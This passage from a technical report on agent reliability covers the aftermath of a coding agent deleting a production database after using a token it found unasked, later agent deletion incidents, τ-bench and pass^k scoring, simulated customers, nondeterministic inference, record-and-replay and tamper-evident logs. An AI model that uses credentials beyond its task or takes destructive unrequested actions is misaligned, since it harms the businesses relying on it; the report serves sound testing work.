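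They also disagree about backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The successful recovery supports his account. But Crane said that after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, which is a long time for a business that can't see its bookings.

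Railway's chief executive had first told Crane that the deletion should have been impossible, and added, "We have evals for this". Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab describes evals for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive actions for a person to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they covered a different agent with different tools. Cursor's agent had sent its request directly to Railway's API, which at the time carried out deletions immediately.

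Railway has since extended its website's 48-hour deletion delay to the API. The delay protects customers from careless people as well as careless agents, but it covers only some kinds of deletion. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards apply to deleting a whole volume. The Replit agent's command also acted inside the database, so a delay like Railway's would not have stopped it.

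Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still delete the wrong thing if a user grants it access to production and one of the tools can delete things.

### Agent or tool?

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such disasters are failures of tools, not of agents. Madden was writing for Prisma, a database software company that was promoting a new version of its product. Prisma reports that its software already refuses an agent's most destructive commands until a person consents. That check works only if the software detects that an agent is running it, and an agent could still send commands to the database without going through Prisma's software.

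Crane blames both Railway and Cursor, whose written safety rules did not stop the agent. Tom's Hardware found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

Madden is right that better tools are the more dependable fix, because a read-only account stops any model from deleting data. But the agent's behaviour still matters. Nobody asked it to delete anything or look for a token, and a more careful agent would have reported the mismatch and waited.

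Later incidents suggest that the problem persists with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show in October. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count doesn't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

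Developers can test for the behaviour in the PocketOS case without risking any data. They could put a fake production token in an unrelated file, give the agent a staging task with a credential that doesn't match, and see whether the agent uses the token. The token would grant no access and would log each attempt to use it. Like other tests of an agent's judgement, this one would need several runs.

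## Measuring repeated success with τ-bench

τ-bench is a set of test tasks for customer-service agents. Sierra, a company that sells such agents, released it in 2024 together with a measure of how reliably an agent repeats a success. Benchmarks usually report a single success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent that handled a request correctly today would do so again tomorrow. Control-room agents raise the same question, as does any test of whether a coding agent will misuse a token it finds.

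### A mock company with a simulated customer

The "tau" in τ-bench stands for tool, agent and user. Each task takes place in a simulated business with a database, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy, and a customer played by a second language model. The original release has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

The customer model receives private instructions describing the customer's identity and goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent sees only the customer's messages. It has to ask for missing details, look up the records, follow the policy and make the right changes. The airline's policy, for example, allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. If a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the agent should refuse.

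τ-bench's mock is more realistic than Osprey's because its records are consistent with each other and changes persist for the rest of the run. But the shop and airline are fictional, so there is no live system to compare the results with. τ-bench can show whether an agent is consistent across repeated runs, but not whether it would act the same way in production.

### Grading by the final database

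At the end of a run, software compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's replies for any information the task requires, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, so an agent that looks up an order twice still passes if it makes the right change.

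However, the final database shows little about how the agent got there. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The database would be right, but a stranger who guessed a reference could change someone else's booking the same way. A final-state test of magnet Q7 would likewise pass an agent that raised the current to 150 amperes, lost the beam and then lowered the current to the correct 105.

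When the policy requires the agent to refuse a customer's request, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that crashed after its first message could also pass.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trace, and that developers need automated tests for traces as well as results. A trace test can use ordinary software to check the log of tool calls against rules such as "the identity check comes before the first change" or "the setpoint never exceeds 105", however many lookups the agent makes.

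Some rules are harder to express in code. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check τ-bench conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models had far fewer violations overall. The language-model judge in the chemical-plant study performed poorly, so a facility should use one only for rules that ordinary software can't test.

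### The chance of succeeding every time

τ-bench's measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. Testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. They then average the result over all tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times, and the tester wants to estimate pass^4. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21.

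Raising the success rate, 0.75, to the fourth power is quicker, but on average this method gives too high an answer. Here it gives 0.32, which would be correct if the agent's true success rate were 0.75. But eight runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, and the errors in that estimate don't cancel out when it is raised to the fourth power. Seven successes would give 0.59 and five would give 0.15, so one extra success raises the answer by more than one extra failure lowers it.

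If the true success rate is 0.75, the correct value of pass^4 is 0.32. Over many repetitions of the eight-run test, the quick method would average 0.39, while the formula would average 0.32. The formula's individual estimates can still be far below or above the correct value: 0.21 for six successes, 0.50 for seven and 1 for eight. An estimate for one task is therefore very rough, and the average over many tasks is much more informative.

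It also matters that pass^k is calculated for each task before it is averaged across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same 50 per cent success rate as one that succeeds half the time on every task, but pass^4 is 50 per cent for the first agent and about 6 per cent for the second. A facility could find out which tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person, whereas the second agent would be unreliable on every task.

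A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In the eight-run example, pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. This measure makes sense when failed attempts do little harm, as when an agent writes several versions of a program and testing can identify one that works. It is misleading for an agent that issues refunds or sets magnets, because the failed attempts also affect real customers or a real machine.

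### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

Early agents were far from reliable. These results for the airline tasks, from late 2024, come from the project's code repository, *τ-bench*:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

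GPT-4o's chance of solving a task in all four attempts (pass^4) was less than half its chance of solving it in one. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^4 would have been only about 3 per cent, so it must have nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. Some of those failures were probably caused by errors in the benchmark, because no agent can reliably pass a task with a wrong answer key.

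Sierra has since extended the benchmark twice. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers can also act, for example by changing a setting on their phone. The agent has to guide the customer through the repair, and success rates were significantly lower than when the agent did everything itself. The March 2026 version, τ³-bench, added voice conversations and a bank with a large collection of documents to search. Sierra Research's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across the four businesses.

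The telecom tasks are now too easy to separate the best models. In November 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 led the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 99.1 per cent each. The banking tasks are much harder. At the start of December, the leaders on the company's *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page were Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3 per cent, Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5.

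Both pages give one score per model and leave out pass^k. This hardly matters for the telecom leaders, whose pass^4 must be at least 96 per cent if 99.1 per cent is the average success rate. But a bank choosing an agent would need to know the banking leader's pass^4, which could be anywhere from 7 to 51 per cent, depending on whether the model fails the same tasks every time.

### Errors in the answer key

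*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every task in the original benchmark and found that its errors limited any agent's score to about 70 per cent on the airline tasks and 92 per cent on the shop tasks. For example, an agent that followed the policy would have failed a shop task because the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. It would also have failed an airline task in which the key required giving a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight who didn't want to change or cancel the reservation.

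Other tasks had several good outcomes but accepted only one. In one task, a new booking could include either no bags or three free ones, but the answer key required no bags. The customer's instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", but only one card counted as correct. An agent that guesses will pass some of these runs and fail others, so the vague wording makes it look less consistent than it is.

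Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, filled in the missing details and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They then ran three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

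On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. So the errors had distorted the ranking as well as lowered the scores, and a company relying on the original results could have chosen the wrong agent.

The same study looked at which mistakes lead to failure. Actions that change the database made up only 14 to 18 per cent of the agents' steps. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for each extra or missing lookup. The grading method explains part of this difference, since an extra change usually leaves the database in the wrong state and an extra lookup can't. But changes also cause the damage on a live system, so they are the right place for safeguards.

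Cuadron and colleagues tested one such safeguard, in which the agent asks the customer to confirm each change before making it. On the corrected airline tasks, this raised Qwen3's success rate from 58.0 to 68.7 per cent, and adding a reminder of the policy before each change raised it to 78.7 per cent. This is encouraging for systems like Osprey that ask an operator to approve every write. However, the simulated customer reads every request and has instructions that describe the desired result, so its job is easier than that of a tired operator looking at a channel name and a number.

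Sierra has also corrected its own versions. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, notes that the latest τ²-bench release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. The grading software needed repairs too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of the banking test that fixed grading errors in runs where the agent had recovered from a problem, which is behavior a reliability test should reward.

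Even with a correct answer key, a test score is unreliable if the agent has already seen the answers. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed the results of one agent design in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

Control room staff who write their own tests will make similar mistakes. When several good models fail the same task every time, someone should check the answer key for errors before attributing the failures to the models.

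### Simulated customers and real people

The simulated customer is also part of the mock, and how realistically it behaves affects the score. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who played the same roles in the same 165 tasks. They then repeated the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

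The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8 per cent, when most of the general-purpose models played the customer. The researchers describe these simulated customers as an "easy mode", because they give all their details at the start, stay polite and rarely complain when the agent makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

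Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered the task successful in 71 per cent of the runs that the software marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it passed. The software wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because a customer can't see the database and may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. The study also used the original tasks, including those with wrong answers. But the mismatch is large enough that a company should not treat the benchmark score as a measure of customer satisfaction.

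Seshadri and colleagues ran a smaller study with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using 18 shop tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, which they set from five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate averaged 50 per cent. The overall rate with American participants was close to this, at 45.2 per cent, but the differences at individual levels were much larger. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60 per cent, its success rate with people was 39.0 per cent.

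Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical effect. The researchers picked tasks that had failed five times out of five, and some of those would have succeeded in a sixth run with the same simulated customer. This can't easily explain the drop on the moderate tasks. Their original score of 60 per cent was below the average of about 68 per cent across all 115 shop tasks, so chance would have raised it in a repeat test, but it fell to 39.

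The agent also succeeded more often for white speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent of tasks) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent). A test with a single simulated customer would not reveal this difference.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all the shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same customer model. The customer's wording also varies between runs, so pass^k measures the consistency of the agent and the customer together.

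Simulated customers are hard to make more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on 50 tasks. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent. It checks whether the customer follows its instructions, which helps testers discard runs that the customer spoiled, but it doesn't measure realism.

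Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Control rooms can do something even simpler and save the requests that operators type. The request in Osprey's tutorial for the beam current "over the last 24", with no unit, is more like a real person's message than most simulated ones are. Unnaturally tidy requests might also help a model detect that it is being tested.

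### Rewording requests and breaking tools

An agent that passes the same task eight times may still fail when someone rephrases it or a tool stops responding. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for both problems. They used a benchmark of general assistant tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had found to be free of errors.

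They first ran each task five times without changing anything. They turned off random word choice where possible, but results still varied for numerical reasons. To measure this variation, they calculated each task's outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Unlike pass^k, this measure doesn't reward ability, since an agent that always fails also scores 1.

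The two qualities often diverge. In March 2026, the project's results page, *Benchmark*, showed one agent with a success rate of 65.4 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.31, and another with a success rate of 32.1 per cent and a consistency of 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

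Across repeated runs, the agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the 13 agents on the results page scored 0.82 to 0.89 for using the same mix of actions and 0.70 to 0.79 for using the same sequence. This makes traces harder to compare, because an auditor can't assume an unusual order is a sign of trouble.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times without changing its meaning. The researchers divided the success rate on the new versions by the rate on the original and capped the result at 1, so a result of 1 means that rewording did not lower the success rate. Results on the airline tasks ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, and five of the 13 agents were below 0.90. A facility that tests its agent with one carefully written request could therefore overestimate how well the agent will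 respond to a different operator.

The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent by adding faults such as timeouts and login errors. This had surprisingly little effect. Twelve of the 13 agents kept at least 95 per cent of their original success rate, and the other kept 81 per cent.

These faults were fairly easy to handle, however, because an error message alerts the agent, which can then try again. Silent faults, such as Osprey's EPICS connector dropping channels from group readings, are more dangerous. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes a way to test for them, using a layer around each tool that can return altered results as well as error messages. Its own experiments used only two runs per setting, so they can detect only frequent failures.

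A facility could add the same kind of layer to Osprey through a custom connector for its mock control system. In one useful test, the connector would carry out a write but report a timeout. For example, an agent might be asked to raise the current in magnet Q7, initially 100 amperes, by 5 amperes. After the timeout, a careful agent would read the setpoint before doing anything else, but a careless one might assume the write had failed, read the new value of 105 as its starting point, and raise the current to 110. The tester could repeat the fault with several wordings of the request and calculate pass^k, counting a run as a success only if the setpoint never went above 105.

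## Reproducing an agent's run from a recording

Suppose an agent in one of those tests raises magnet Q7 to 110 amperes instead of 105. A developer will usually run the agent again to study the fault, but the second run may go perfectly. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures return. They collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks, then ran each task three more times with the same settings. The same failure appeared in 68 per cent of the reruns, and only 41 per cent of the failures came back all three times. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, so these figures are approximate. Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

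With a good enough recording, the developer can go back to the original run instead of hoping for another one like it.

### Why a second run can differ

The best-known cause of differences between runs is sampling, in which the model chooses each next word partly at random. Developers can often turn it off by setting the model's "temperature" to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable word. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that some leading models may no longer accept this setting.

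The outside world also changes between runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the later one because it was receiving too many requests. On an accelerator, the beam may have drifted, or someone may have changed a magnet.

The provider may also have updated the model without changing its name. Luan and colleagues requested `deepseek-v4-flash` throughout, but they note that this name doesn't identify a fixed version. No one can tell from their records which version produced the replies.

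A rerun can differ even if none of this has changed and the temperature is 0, because the model's arithmetic can depend on other users' requests.

### How the order of addition changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, each addition makes 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1,000 and the second makes 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each word.

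*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar four-number sum to explain why the order of addition varies. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch has only one request, the graphics processor may split that request's sum between two processing units to keep both busy, which adds the numbers in pairs. With four requests, each unit can take whole sums and add them from left to right. The result for one user therefore depends on how busy the server is.

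Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results every time, but changing the batch size changed the results. It showed that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame nondeterminism on parallel processing units finishing in an unpredictable order.

The company then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

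That difference is harmless in itself, but the model builds on every word it has written, so the answers diverged further. In an agent, a small difference can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical with the new kernels, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

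### Deterministic inference in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer this kind of inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the batch-invariant kernels. vLLM has a similar mode, which its guide still labelled a beta in November 2026. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists dozens of tested models and support for processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

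These modes can slow down a shared server. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), making just one of 11 simultaneous requests deterministic cut the server's total output by 56 per cent, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

Newer designs slow the model much less. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and, during text generation, fill each batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size so that the order of addition stays the same. Their system produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM. Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection for a facility that runs its own model.

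Average scores can hide this problem. In the same study, Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. With standard settings, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. A company comparing models could ignore such a small change in accuracy, but an investigator trying to reproduce a particular run could not ignore the changes in output.

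The guarantee holds only for the same model, software and hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can change a model's responses. A facility that rents a model over the internet usually controls none of these factors.

A deterministic agent can still be unreliable. The model will repeat its answer only if it receives exactly the same text, and a magnet reading of 104.98 amperes instead of 104.97 changes the text. Testers therefore still need varied trials and measures such as pass^k.

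### Recording the replies and playing them back

Record and replay avoids the need for the model to repeat itself. It works in five steps:

1. During the original run, the harness saves every exchange with the model and the tools, along with the clock readings and random numbers that the agent's code uses.
2. To replay the run, a developer restarts the agent's code with the same task and settings.
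3. When the code calls the model or a tool, the replay software returns the saved reply without contacting either.
4. The developer can choose some parts to run live, such as a tool with a new safety check.
5. If the code asks for something the recording doesn't contain, the replay stops.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an open-source version of this method. Developers add a one-line label to each function that calls the model, calls a tool or decides what the agent does next. Each time one of these functions runs, Chronicle saves its input, output and details such as the model version in a record called an envelope. It numbers the envelopes, so the agent's second model call is `agent[2]`.

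In a full replay, every reply comes from the recording. This reproduces the run without any model calls, but it can't test a change to a tool because the tool never runs. Chronicle's main contribution is cut-point replay, in which the developer runs chosen calls live and takes the others from the recording.

In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent receives a request worth about $1,000, but treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. A developer then adds a limit to the trading tool. In the cut-point test, the model's first reply comes from the recording, so the tool receives the same faulty order. The tool and the final model call run live, and the test passes if the limit blocks the sale. If the tool's reply also came from the recording, the sale would appear to go through whether or not the limit worked.

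Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including an oversized refund and the deletion of a production file. They compared cut-point tests with tests that took every reply from the recording:

| Test | Cut-point replay | Every reply from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the faulty tool | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Accepted the repaired tool and harmless edits | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Caught small changes to the repaired tools | 51 of 192 | 0 of 192 |

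The 192 changes in the last row were automatic edits, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 did not change the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the undetected edits let the original unsafe action through.

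Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per call, or 0.008 per cent of a model call lasting 300 milliseconds, and at most 1.44 kilobytes of data. With a real model on a laptop, any delay from recording was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between calls. Twenty full replays of each incident were identical.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch. Each agent had only three steps and used a simulated model, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Chronicle also can't yet record parallel tool calls or reproduce a saved error. The inability to reproduce errors matters in a control room, where a failure may begin with a timeout.

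Developers also have to label every relevant function. If they forget one that reads the clock, it will return the current time during a replay of last week's run.

### When a revised agent makes a new request

The earlier episode in which an agent set Q7 to 109 amperes makes a good test of replay. The magnet's current rises by 1 ampere per second, and the recording contains four calls:

1. Read the setpoint: 100 amperes.
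2. Write 105: accepted.
3. Read the measured current after one second: 101 amperes.
4. Write 109: accepted.

A developer changes the agent so that it waits another five seconds and reads the current again before correcting any shortfall. In the replay, the first three calls match the recording. The revised agent then requests a second reading of the measured current, which the original agent never took.

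The replay software could return the last recorded value, 101, but the real current would have reached 105 by then. The agent might conclude that the power supply was stuck.

Forwarding the request to the live magnet would be worse. Suppose another team is using Q7 today and has set it to 80 amperes. The agent reads 80, calculates a shortfall of 25 and asks for 130. If the replay software forwards writes as well as reads, last week's request will change the real magnet during the other team's experiment. Even if it forwards only reads, the resulting trace will mix data from two different days and won't match any run that took place.

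The replay should therefore stop and report a divergence. Luan and colleagues' replay system, SymTrace, compares the position and content of each request with the recording. It stops at the first mismatch and reports it, without looking further ahead for a similar request.

Chronicle's looser check counts the calls to each function and raises an error if a count differs from the original run, but Chawla and Koul acknowledge that it can miss calls made in a different order. With this check alone, an agent that reads Q8 before Q7, when the original read Q7 first, would receive the two values swapped, so a control room should use the stricter check.

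Here the divergence shows that the change took effect in the right place, so a divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the new agent is wrong. To find out what the agent does next, the developer can continue the run on a simulated magnet, starting with a setpoint of 105 and a current of 101 that is still rising.

Replaying the saved reply "accepted" doesn't repeat the write, so whoever replays the run has to set the simulation to the values the agent wrote. Otherwise, the agent would proceed as if it had written 105 while the simulated magnet was still set to 100. Luan and colleagues warn about the same problem with web services.

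### What counts as the same run

A restored simulation can look identical to the original and still behave differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test environment at 24 points. Its tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model. When the tools failed 5 per cent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored copies diverged from the original run, and when they failed 20 per cent of the time, 20 of the copies diverged.

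The saved files left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored this position, all 24 copies matched the original. Even before the fix, copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another, so a team that compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that its replay was exact.

The result also depends on what the team compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They tried it with the documented settings and again with the random-number generator reset before every step:

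| What had to match | Documented settings | Random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most mismatches in the first row came from login tokens with different expiry times, and these differences rarely affected the final database. But a live agent might react to the changed text, so ignoring them isn't always safe. For a control room, a sensible minimum is for the replay to reproduce every command sent to the machine and every reading that came back.

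Even a match on all three measures doesn't guarantee that two copies will behave the same way afterwards. Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two copies that matched on all three. The copies gave the same reply but stored different data, because their random-number generators were in different states.

### Reproducing, explaining and predicting

An exact replay lets a developer watch a failure as often as necessary, but it may not reveal the cause. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a hidden instruction in a message and issues a refund it shouldn't. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but it made the decision one step earlier. Models that only read transcripts are bad at finding such steps, and Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14 per cent on the Who&When benchmark.

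Shah instead proposes an experiment in which the software keeps the steps before a chosen point, lets the agent decide again from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. An early, irrelevant step can look important in this test, because rerunning the agent from there also reruns the later, decisive step. Shah therefore selects the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in small artificial examples, but Shah did not test its accuracy on real failures.

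*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a control for the possibility that an agent may simply do better on a second attempt. The study gave 13 models 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop. For each run, the model chose one step and a replacement action. The software restored the shop to that point, carried out the new action and let the original agent finish the job five times. It then did the same with the original action and subtracted that success rate from the first. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an improvement of 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

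A successful repair doesn't prove that the model found the original cause. Resetting Q7 from 109 to 105 amperes would fix the final value, but the error occurred because the agent had not waited for the current to rise.

A model that is good at explaining failures afterwards may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise runs step by step, with one chance to replace an action before it caused an irreversible change. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest live supervisor.

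Recordings are even worse at predicting what a different agent would do. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restored coding jobs partway through and let either the same model or another one finish them. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 35 per cent when the same model continued. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from a recording of the new model doing the whole job alone. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. The sample is small because the models solved very few of the tasks.

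A recording also can't show what happens when the input changes. The recording of the order for 1,000 shares can show that the new limit blocks that order, but not whether it would block one for 900. Developers need fresh runs in a simulation to test new requests, models or machine conditions. Recordings are most useful for checking that an old failure doesn't return.

### What the trace must contain

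A trace that is good enough for an auditor to read may not be good enough to replay. Luan and colleagues save the task, starting state, settings, every exchange with the model and tools, the order of events and the dependencies between them. Together with the random-number position from Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, this suggests the following minimum for the Q7 run:

| Part of the trace | What to save |
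|---|---|
| Task | The operator's exact words and any earlier conversation |
| Starting state | Q7's setpoint and measured current, plus the state of any simulation |
| Software | Versions of the agent's code and tools, and all settings |
| Model | Exact version, if the provider reveals it, and sampling settings |
| Model calls | The complete input and reply, including the tool descriptions |
| Tool calls | Name, arguments, and the full reply or error |
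| Time and chance | Clock readings, random numbers and the generator's position |
| Order | The sequence of all events, including calls that overlapped |

A log that shortens long tool replies would save space but prevent an exact replay.

Chronicle produces traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, so existing monitoring programs can display them. The format doesn't guarantee that a trace is complete, though.

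Full recordings may contain passwords and personal data. Chawla and Koul remove secrets before saving anything, which is safer than cleaning the file later. But replacing every secret with the same word hides which secrets were identical, and that can matter. In one of Liu and Lu's replays, the agent used a single login token throughout, so logging out cancelled it and a later request failed. In another replay of the same run, the agent had 20 different tokens, and the later request succeeded because its token was still valid. Labels such as "token 1" and "token 2" would hide the secrets but still show which requests used the same token.

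### Protecting the recording

A replay is weak evidence if somebody could have edited the recording. Suppose an engineer changes the logged write from 109 to 105 to hide the mistake with Q7. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make such changes detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code.

Each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the engineer edits the fourth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fifth. The engineer could recalculate the fifth entry and all later ones, so the facility should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that neither the engineer nor the agent can change. An auditor can then recalculate the chain and compare it with the hashes stored there. This also reveals deleted entries, except any added since the last hash was sent.

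SymTrace uses hashes only to confirm that replayed steps match the recorded ones. That check wouldn't detect tampering if someone replaced both a record and its hash.

Tamper-evident logs can't show that an entry was true or complete when it was written. If a bug makes the harness log 105 while sending 109 to the magnet, the hash chain will still be valid. Comparing the recording with the accelerator's own archive would expose the mismatch.

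## The same shop run in simulation and in reality

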